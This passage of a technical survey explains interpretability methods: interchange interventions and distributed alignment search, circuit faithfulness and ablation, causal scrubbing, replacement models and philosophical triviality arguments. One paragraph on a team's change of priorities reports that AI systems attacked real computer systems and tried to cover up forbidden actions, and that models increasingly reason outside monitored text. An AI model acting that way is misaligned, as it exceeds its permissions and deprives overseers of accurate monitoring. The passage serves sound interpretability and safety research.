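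As a control, the same team applied DAS to random, untrained networks. It could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure, but their results support this only for small networks.

### Where the method stands

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares DAS with rival methods on language models, using fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. One task consists of multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a brown box is. The algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The input pairs make it possible to distinguish these two variables. Suppose the base has options labelled A, B, C and D with the fourth correct, and the source has options labelled P, Q,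 R and S with the second correct. Transplanting the position from the source into the base should make the model answer B, while transplanting the letter should make it answer Q.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer holds a list of activations for every token. The table gives the mean IIA, in per cent, over all layers of Google's Gemma-2 model, with the best layer in brackets.

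| What the test transplants | Letter | Position |
|---|---|---|
| All activations for the token | 61 (100) | 44 (77) |
| Individual activations chosen by training | 84 (99) | 63 (84) |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, chosen by training | 73 (90) | 51 (65) |
| A subspace learned by DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. On this benchmark, its features were no better than plain activations. The first row scores 100 because in some layers the last token's activations already determine the answer, so transplanting all of them brings the source's letter along with everything else. The low score for position shows that this transplant doesn't isolate a variable.

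DAS had the best average score on most tasks. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because DAS is the only method that uses the algorithm to build its features; the others use it only to select features, if at all. DAS did less well on questions about cities, where it transferred a city's country correctly in 57 per cent of swaps on average. No method gave more than weak evidence of a carry digit in two-digit addition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear components later improved the scores substantially, although more flexible maps also make a match less informative.

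DAS is slow when researchers don't know where in the network to look, because it has to train a new rotation for every candidate layer and subspace size. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search first. It measures how each change to a variable in the algorithm alters the algorithm's output, and how each transplant in the network alters the network's output. It then matches the two sets of effects using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The matching needs no gradient descent and indicates which parts of the network to examine more closely.

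| Task | Full DAS | DAS after PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 4-bit binary numbers | 99.1 per cent in 55 seconds | 99.1 per cent in 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions (Gemma-2) | 89.6 per cent in 510 minutes | 87.5 per cent in 25 minutes |

The small loss on multiple-choice questions came from the position variable, whose IIA fell from 92.2 to 88.1 per cent, while IIA for the letter hardly changed. PLOT can also choose the transplant without DAS. On the equality task, this gave an IIA of 99.3 per cent in 4 seconds, against 99.7 per cent in 184 seconds for DAS, and it used individual units without rotation. PLOT may shift a unit by more or less than the full difference between base and source, so the transplant isn't always a plain swap. On the multiple-choice questions, PLOT alone reached 86.1 per cent in 68 minutes. An older method that selects from the main directions of variation in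 the activations reached 85.7 per cent in 15 minutes, so PLOT is more useful there as a guide for DAS.

### How Llama adds months

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, usually answers correctly when asked what month is six months after August. Other researchers had found that such models arrange the months in a circle, which suggests that the model moves six steps round the circle. It could instead add 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used interchange interventions to find out which method the model uses.

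They trained DAS separately on questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, with subspaces of up to 8 or 16 dimensions. In all three calendar and clock tasks, they could transplant the starting point and the number of steps with an IIA above 95 per cent just before a block of units in layer 18. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the result of the calculation became available. The model therefore seems to combine the inputs at this point. The circle of months or weekdays did not appear there until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the calculation.

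Both hypotheses are compatible with these scores, so the decisive experiment transplanted activations between tasks. When the source was "6 + 8 =" and the base was a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the intervention, and it did so at least 40 per cent of the time on all three tasks. In the other direction, transplanting from the August question into a sum made the model output 14. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but transplanting from them produced different numbers, which could not happen if the activations encoded only a position on a circle of twelve months.

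This reverse transplant gave the expected number in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never produced the name of a month. The model often had the right total even when its answer was wrong. For month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplant gave the correct total (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time.

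Feucht and colleagues then found 28 units that do the adding, about 0.2 per cent of the block in layer 18. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the block to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units fall into groups that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A group with period 2 registers whether the total is odd or even, and one with period 10 its last digit. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 7, 12 or 24.

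This is better evidence for an algorithm than a high IIA on one task, because DAS learned its subspaces on each task separately, and nothing in its training ensured that a transplant from one task to another would work. But the finding covers only one model and questions that involve adding, and the study doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

### What a high IIA leaves untested

Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but does not establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. One reason, which Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, is that IIA depends only on the algorithm's answer after each swap, not on how the algorithm reaches it. In the multiple-choice algorithm, for example, a lookup table assigns each question the position of its right option. Any other procedure that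 found the same positions would get the same score, although finding the right option is surely the harder part of the task.

The results also depend on the choice of inputs. Mueller's team excluded all questions that the model answers wrongly, so their scores apply only where the model and the algorithm already agree. Muratore and Mathis found subspaces for the position of the right option in questions whose options were labelled with capital letters, then changed the labels. The transplants worked every time with lowercase letters, but less than half the time when the base had digits as labels. The model answers 95 per cent of questions with digit labels correctly, so it must partly rely on something else to answer them.

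Transplants can also create states that no input produces, even though each transplanted value is natural. In the equality network, copying only the second unit from (0, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) makes the first two units both 1, which no input can do because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The network still gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so this pair raises the score of a wrong alignment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such unnatural states.

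Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. Chang and colleagues report separate scores for pairs in which the variable changes and pairs in which it stays the same. In the equality network, separate scores would expose a part with no effect on the output, because it scores 0 per cent when the variable changes and 100 per cent when it stays the same. The search for a further rotation that revealed the separate words in BERT is also useful, because it tests what else a subspace contains.

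Muratore and Mathis compare the model's whole distribution over the possible answers, not just its top choice. Instead of an algorithm, the investigator writes a list of the answers that a variable can lead to and a rule for which one to expect after a swap. For the multiple-choice task, the list is the question's own labels in order, and the rule is that the answer to the base question should take the position of the answer to the source question. The training target is the model's own probability for each label on the source question.

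They tested this on school science questions, of which Gemma-2 answers about 80 per cent correctly. After a transplant, the model gave the source's answer in 94.8 per cent of 589 new pairs. The difference matters most where the model had answered the source question wrongly. In those cases, the transplant made the model repeat its wrong answer on the base question 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.1 per cent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark's usual score, however, the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher, at 71.5 per cent against 70.0 per cent. That score rewards correct answers, so it partly measures how well the subspace fits the task rather than the model.

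With the same data and amount of training, this method does about as well as DAS on the benchmark's multiple-choice task. It does worse on the questions about cities, where the model's probabilities are spread over many answers. For the carry digit, the investigator has to solve the sum before writing the list of answers, so the method saves little work. With the list, the investigator can also request an answer without any source question. The model gave the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of new multiple-choice cases but only 63.7 per cent of new carry-digit cases, where chance is 50 per cent.

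Comparing whole distributions of answers still tests only the network's output. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that several subspaces may pass their test, and that one of them may change the answer through a mechanism unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent.

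## Circuits and replacement models: testing a simplified network

Interchange interventions need a proposed algorithm to compare with the network. Researchers can also simplify the network itself, either by keeping a small part of it, called a circuit, and disabling the rest, or by training a second, more readable network to stand in for it. They can compare the simplified network's answers with the original's, but it is harder to tell whether the simplified network reaches those answers in the same way.

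### Three tests for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to predict the next word of an unfinished sentence about two people. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, and the circuit includes 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

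To measure performance, Wang and colleagues took the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Let F(M) be the average of this difference for the full model M, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C still works. C \ K means C without the parts in K. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts of C.
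- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is a set K of other parts of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, and its score difference is 3 whether one copy works or both do. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the network, the circuit's score difference drops to 0 while the network's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both copies is complete. It is also minimal, because after we remove one copy, removing the other takes the difference from 3 to 0.

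GPT-2 has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name instead.

Their circuit reached 87 per cent of the full model's score difference of 3.56. Every part passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1 per cent. The circuit also looked complete when they chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the worst K, they found a gap of 3.09, so the circuit fails the completeness test as defined.

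A simpler circuit, without the spare heads or the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the larger circuit came within 0.46. But tests with random choices of K showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the circuit that leaves out more of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict what would make GPT-2 fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent without an extra sentence and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John". They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the prediction tested their account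 on a new kind of sentence.

### What to put in place of a disabled part

A disabled part still has to pass some value on to the rest of the network. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input.

The choice can change the score of even a tiny circuit. Suppose a network has two components, p and q, and outputs the smaller of their values. Both components are 1 on one input and 3 on another, so the outputs are 1 and 3, with an average of 2. To test the claim that p alone is the circuit, we have to replace q.

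| Ablation | Values given to q | Outputs | Share of the full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 per cent |
| Mean | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 75 per cent |
| Resample from the other input | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 50 per cent |

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average. Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies between inputs. If q were 2 on both inputs, neither method would change it, so p would score 100 per cent. Zero ablation would still give 0.

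The choice of inputs to average over matters for the same reason. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so an average over them would preserve information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that published circuits' scores were highly sensitive to such choices. They listed six, including whether to disable whole components or single connections, and at which tokens to do so. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, had specified their circuit by its connections but tested it by disabling whole heads.

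Some researchers work in the opposite direction, running the network on an altered sentence and restoring only the circuit's original activations. Miller and colleagues point out that information from the original sentence can then also flow through connections outside the circuit. Disabling everything outside the circuit prevents this. They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

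Many later studies try more than one ablation, and sometimes the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that was given sums with answers one too high and learned to add the extra one. Disabling certain heads made it give ordinary sums every time, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value specific to each question.

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), faithfulness varied more under zero ablation. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads scored higher than the circuit on several languages when everything else was set to zero. But disabling that set did much less damage than disabling the circuit. The paper suggests that zero ablation may raise a score by removing heads that interfere with the task.

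A method can also be less sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by comparing their effects before and after other heads have been disabled, which helps to find the spare ones. Its ranking scored 0.94 to 0.97 with four kinds of replacement, while disabling one head at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes an approach that is safer when methods disagree. It reports how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes with the replacement, without assuming that one circuit is right for every test.

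Researchers have also changed the definitions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if disabling it does about as much damage as disabling the entire network. This is the 2022 condition with K equal to the whole circuit. It detects a spare copy of the mechanism without a search through countless subsets, but it can miss failures that appear only when part of the circuit is gone. The same paper defines faithfulness as a ratio:

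(circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled)

A perfect circuit scores 1, so a score above 1 is also a mismatch. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scores 3.48 on sentences that are easy to misread. The circuit probably left out features that push towards the other reading, just as Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit left out heads that push against the right name.

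### Causal scrubbing

The tests above show which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what those parts do. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about both. It has five steps:

1. State the hypothesis as a simple causal model and match its variables to parts of the network.
2. Choose an input and work out the value of each variable.
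3. Replace the activation of each matched part with one from another input that gives its variable the same value. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use any input at random.
4. Run the rest of the network and record its performance.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the average with the original network's.

If the hypothesis is true, these replacements shouldn't affect performance. When one part feeds several others, the full procedure may send each of them a different replacement for its output, so it treats every path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues say this often makes the method impractical.

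We can try the test on the small network from earlier sections, which computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs a − 2b. One hypothesis is that a and b depend only on how many inputs are 1. If so, when the input is (1, 0), we can replace either activation with its value for (0, 1). Neither replacement changes the activation, so the hypothesis passes.

Another hypothesis is that a stores x₁, b stores x₂, and the output shows whether they differ. We may now replace a with its value on (1, 1), where x₁ is also 1. This changes both a and the output from 1 to 2, so scrubbing correctly rejects the hypothesis.

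Suppose someone claims that a and b each store both inputs, and that the network compares the x₁ stored in a with the x₂ stored in b. This is false, since a is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the only input that matches (1, 0) in both numbers is (1, 0) itself, so scrubbing changes nothing and the network performs as well as before.

An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. If we transplant a from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the hypothesis predicts an output of 1, because the stored x₁ is 1 and the stored x₂ is 0, but the network outputs 2. When we transplant a, the prediction matches the network's output for only 6 of the 16 pairs of inputs. Causal abstraction requires the right effects when a variable changes, but scrubbing only makes replacements that keep the variables the same. Scrubbing therefore has fewer replacements available to test a more detailed hypothesis.

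Scrubbing can be stricter in other cases, because making separate replacements for each path produces mixtures of inputs that ordinary interchange interventions can't. But it usually compares averages, so errors can cancel. If the replacements raise the output by 1 on half the inputs and lower it by 1 on the rest, the average stays the same, but a test that compares each output separately would show an error on every input.

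### Replacing parts of a network with learned features

Even a small circuit can be hard to understand if each of its units responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of a language model's blocks of units with learned features. They trained the features to reproduce each block's output with only a few active at once, hoping that each feature would stand for a recognisable concept.

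The features reproduce each block's output imperfectly, so the method adds error terms. If a block outputs 5 on some prompt and the features add up to 4.6, an error term of 0.4 makes up the difference. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, provided the attention patterns, which set how much each head reads from each token, are also copied from the original run. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features describe the network. If much of the effect passes through the error terms, the features leave much of the computation unexplained.

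Researchers then draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes directly to others. They remove the weakest contributions to make the graph readable. Because the method copies the attention pattern, the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to the tokens they did.

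The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original network's, so that match can't show whether a graph is right. Researchers test the graph by weakening or strengthening a feature in the original network. They change the activations along the direction that represents the feature, then check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Suppose a graph attributes 2 points of the score for "Paris" to a feature for France. Removing that feature from the original network should lower the score by about 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, either the graph is wrong about the feature or other parts of the network have compensated.

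*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a complete second network in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. To make it follow an ordinary, dense network, training also fits "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse activations at layer i, and let fᵢ and gᵢ translate from dense to sparse and back. One part of the training loss is

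Σ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

Another part comes from translating the dense network's activations at some layer, letting the sparse network finish the computation, and comparing the two networks' final predictions. These terms penalise a sparse network that gets the right answers through intermediate steps unrelated to the dense network's.

Training on outputs alone gives no such protection. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

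A counting network could therefore replace a sorting network and give nearly the same answers. But suppose we add 11 to the possible numbers and test the list 1 to 9 followed by 11. An algorithm that sorts the list and compares the result with 1 to 10 will reject this list, but one that only looks for duplicates will accept it.

Sun and Toneva compare networks' internal activations to detect such differences. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the network resembles its own altered copies more than it resembles the other network. A score near 0 means it nearly always resembles its own copies more, and a score near 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this test. Sorting networks averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with counting networks. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with models from another family,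 Pythia, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This agrees with earlier studies in which the two families used different circuits.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was no longer focusing on complete accounts of how networks work. The team had aimed to divide models into understandable components and describe how these interact, but over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

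A complete account had proved difficult, and practical tools had become more urgent. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write, but models increasingly solve problems without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making better progress. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The text these tools produce can also be plausible without being faithful, so it needs testing against the network as much as a circuit does.

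These are good reasons to change priorities, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, arguing that researchers are finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests, including circuits in sparse networks.

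In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a second network is often unnecessary because the original network's units are easier to understand than researchers had thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the units in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting individual units can guarantee a complete picture, since a unit with an innocent meaning might still contribute to a harmful plan in combination with others.

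## Triviality: when permissive maps match any system to any model

To test a model, researchers have to match its states to the system's, and the result depends on which maps they allow. If they allow every map, they can match almost any system to almost any model, so a match is no evidence that the model is faithful. Newman's objection is this same point applied to structures. Requiring the model to predict the effects of interventions makes false matches harder to find, but it doesn't exclude them.

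### A clock that runs any program

An automaton is an abstract computer with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. On a natural first definition, a physical system implements an automaton if we can map its physical states to the automaton's states so that the system follows the rule. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, under this definition, every ordinary object implements every automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs his argument, which runs as follows for an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

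1. Watch a clock for four seconds. It is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in successive seconds s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄.
2. Label s₁ and s₃ "A", and label s₂ and s₄ "B".
3. The clock now passes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does.

With different labels, the same four seconds match an automaton that runs A, B, C, C. The argument requires only that the object is never in the same complete state twice. Putnam thought this was true of all ordinary objects because they are exposed to changing radiation from their surroundings, so the argument would apply to a rock as well as a clock.

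Putnam was arguing against a form of functionalism about the mind, the view that having a mind consists of carrying out the right computation. If a rock carries out every computation, then either rocks have minds or this view is false. The philosopher John Searle argued similarly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that a wall, under the right description, runs WordStar, an early word processor. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle made the general point that syntax, the formal side of a program, is not intrinsic to physics.

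### What the clock would have done

Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃" is not a natural state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and looks instead at what the system would have done in other circumstances. If an automaton's rule takes A to B, the system must move to a state labelled B whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there. A rock that happened to pass through s₁ to s₄ doesn't meet this condition, since a change in the weather could have sent it somewhere else. If the automaton also has a state C that never came up but would lead to D, some physical state must still stand for C, and it would have to lead to one that stands for D.

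These conditions exclude the rock, but Chalmers shows that a simple system, a clock with a dial, can meet them. A good clock passes through its states reliably, whatever the conditions around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton with the rule A → B, B → A, C → D, D → D. We label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, D, D when it is at 2. Each state is then followed by the one the rule requires, for as long as the clock runs. We can match any automaton without inputs in this way, and scratches on a rock can serve as the dial.

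A clock can't match an automaton that responds to inputs, because it does the same thing whatever the input. But a system that records its inputs can. Chalmers compares two programs that print 0 whatever number someone types. One does nothing else, while the other checks whether the number is prime before printing. Suppose the simpler program also keeps a list of everything typed so far. Each possible list is a different physical state, so we can label it with the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs. We do all the prime testing ourselves when we work out these labels. If we add a dial to cover any remaining states, the simpler program meets the definition of implementing the prime tester.

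Chalmers's solution is to require states with parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, and the rule determines how each value depends on the previous list. To implement it, a system needs a separate physical region for each value, and the rule must hold for every combination of values. Suppose an automaton has a left part and a right part, each 0 or 1, and swaps their values at every step. Two switches wired to exchange their settings can implement it. Two clocks can't, however we label their states, because the left clock's next state doesn't depend on the right clock.

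This is a good reply to Searle, since a wall almost certainly has no parts that would interact as WordStar's do. It also allows one system to implement several automata. People may choose which one to describe, but their choice does not determine whether the description is correct.

### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers points out two weaknesses in this definition. One is that it still allows a false match if every part records everything. Suppose an automaton has three parts, and at each step every part of the physical system records the previous contents of all three, together with the input. Each record then determines the whole previous state, so we can label it with whatever value the automaton requires. The records triple in length at every step and are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, so the system would soon be larger than the known universe. It would still meet the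 definition, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count, perhaps because no uniform mechanism lies behind each transition. He leaves the details to future work.

The demand for separate regions may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move variables from place to place, yet they surely implement their programs. But if each value may depend in any way on the state of the whole system, the parts no longer add any constraint, because every system that implements the corresponding automaton without parts also implements the one with parts.

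*Computational Implementation* (2016) holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if it reliably conforms to the model's instructions. It does not define implementation by a map, and it defends not reducing this conformity to anything more basic. This may be right for a computer whose instructions we know, but it is less useful for a trained network, where the difficulty is finding out which instructions, if any, the network conforms to.

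### A theorem about neural networks

Researchers who use alignment maps no longer require each variable to have its own region, because trained networks often spread a variable across many units. Distributed alignment search mixes all the units in a layer, but usually only by a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it, with a perfect fit for every interchange intervention.

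A small case shows how the proof works. Take the earlier two-unit network, in which h₁ and h₂ each mix the inputs x₁ and x₂. It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, and so only when both inputs are 1. Now consider an odd algorithm for the same task. It works out whether the two inputs are equal, calls the answer V, and outputs "true" if they are equal and x₁ is 1. It always gives the right answer, although neither of the network's units registers whether the inputs are equal. We can build a map that makes it fit:

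1. Number the inputs, so that (0, 0) is 1, (1, 0) is 2, (0, 1) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4.
2. Re-describe the activations for input n as the pair (n, n). The first number will stand for V, and the second for everything else.
3. Transplant the first number. If the base is input 2 and the source is input 4, the result is (4, 2).
4. Choose which activations (4, 2) stands for. We are free to do so because no input produces two different numbers. The algorithm predicts "true", since the source's inputs are equal and the base has x₁ = 1, so we choose activations that add up to more than 1.8, such as h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1.
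5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, using different activations each time so that the map stays invertible.

The network and the algorithm now agree on all 16 combinations of base and source, so IIA is 100 per cent. But the map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network does little more than turn large sums into "true" and small ones into "false".

For larger networks, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The table shows why it needs each condition.

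| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| We can number the possible inputs (they are countable) | Gives every input its own code, and leaves plenty of unused activations for the mixed cases |
| No layer loses information about the input | Makes it possible to recover the code from the activations |
| Every output is reachable from every layer | Guarantees activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts |
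| The network has enough room | Provides a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare one in each layer to carry the remaining information |
| The network solves the task | Makes network and algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

Texts and digital images meet the first condition, but the second excludes some networks. The first layer of the hand-built network for the equality task computes only differences, so its activations are the same whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). An algorithm that stores the first object must distinguish these cases, and no map can recover information that the layer has lost. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly lose no information if their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail for language models with very large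 vocabularies, though it seems to hold well enough in practice.

The proof relies on both weaknesses Chalmers found. Each new variable depends on a whole layer rather than its own region, and each encodes the entire input, as every part of the giant system did. The records in that system had to grow at every step, but in the theorem a single unit can hold a code of any length because a real number has infinitely many digits.

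### Maps that researchers could find

A perfect map may exist even if nobody can find it. Training fits a map to a limited sample of interventions, and a lookup table for that sample does not determine how to map any others. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what they could learn in practice by training reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps.

The first experiment returned to the equality task, where IIA for the equality relations dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps. With non-linear maps, it was close to 100 per cent in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stored these relations. The most complex map also reached over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where chance is 50 per cent.

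The theorem doesn't cover that untrained network, because it can't do the task. The likely explanation is that its activations still contain most of the information in the inputs, so the map can learn to compare the objects by itself. Sutter and colleagues scored the maps on new inputs, but a map that had learned the comparison would pass that test too.

For their second task, Sutter and colleagues used the one about two people that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA on all four models before any training, although the two smallest never learn the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per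 cent at every stage of training. Linear maps approached that score only when the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they had chosen. Let P, Q and R be three comparisons between objects. One algorithm computes both "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes Q and "P or R", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to store the intermediate values of the first algorithm in particular units, and another to store those of the second.

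With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned fitted perfectly from the second layer on, while the other algorithm scored about 75 per cent on one network and 65 per cent on the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished on one network, and both algorithms scored 100 per cent on the other. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained networks, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network had learned and the test could no longer identify it.

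### Maps that they could not find

Sutter and colleagues could not find some of the maps that the theorem leads one to expect. On the equality task, they also tried the first-argument algorithm, which stores the first object and which DAS had failed to fit. Its IIA again stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. To check whether the information was missing, they sampled 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network seemed to keep the inputs distinct.

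The distinctions had become small, however. By the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on at least one. At the input, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. A map that recovers the first object has to magnify tiny differences that are of little use to the network.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 interventions, it scored over 99 per cent on those same cases. When they used 1.28 million, it never scored above 55 per cent, even on its training data. They conclude that the map was too small to represent such a complicated function. A larger map might succeed, so the low score doesn't prove that the network lacks the first-argument algorithm. But it does show that the theorem's guarantee can be useless in practice to someone with a particular kind of map and limited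 data.

The language-model result was also fragile. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also occur in the training sentences. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and a linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had evidently depended on the particular names, so testing on new names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which testing on new sentences had failed to do.

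### Restricting the map or charging for it

The simplest defence is to allow only linear maps. In the two-unit network, for example, no rotation can make the odd algorithm fit. For the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0), the algorithm predicts "true", which requires h₁ + h₂ to exceed 1.8. Transplanting along any single direction leaves the sum at 1.35 or less, and transplanting along both directions gives 0.

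This restriction is reasonable if networks store each variable along particular directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list many successful studies that assume it, on topics from arithmetic to grammar. They knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. A model trained on the board game Othello once seemed to need a non-linear map, but later work found the board state with a linear one.

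Some smaller networks are exceptions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of these networks represented each symbol by the direction of a pattern of activations and its position by the pattern's size. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, much as the single number 37 stores two digits. No rotation can separate them, so someone who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the positions separately.

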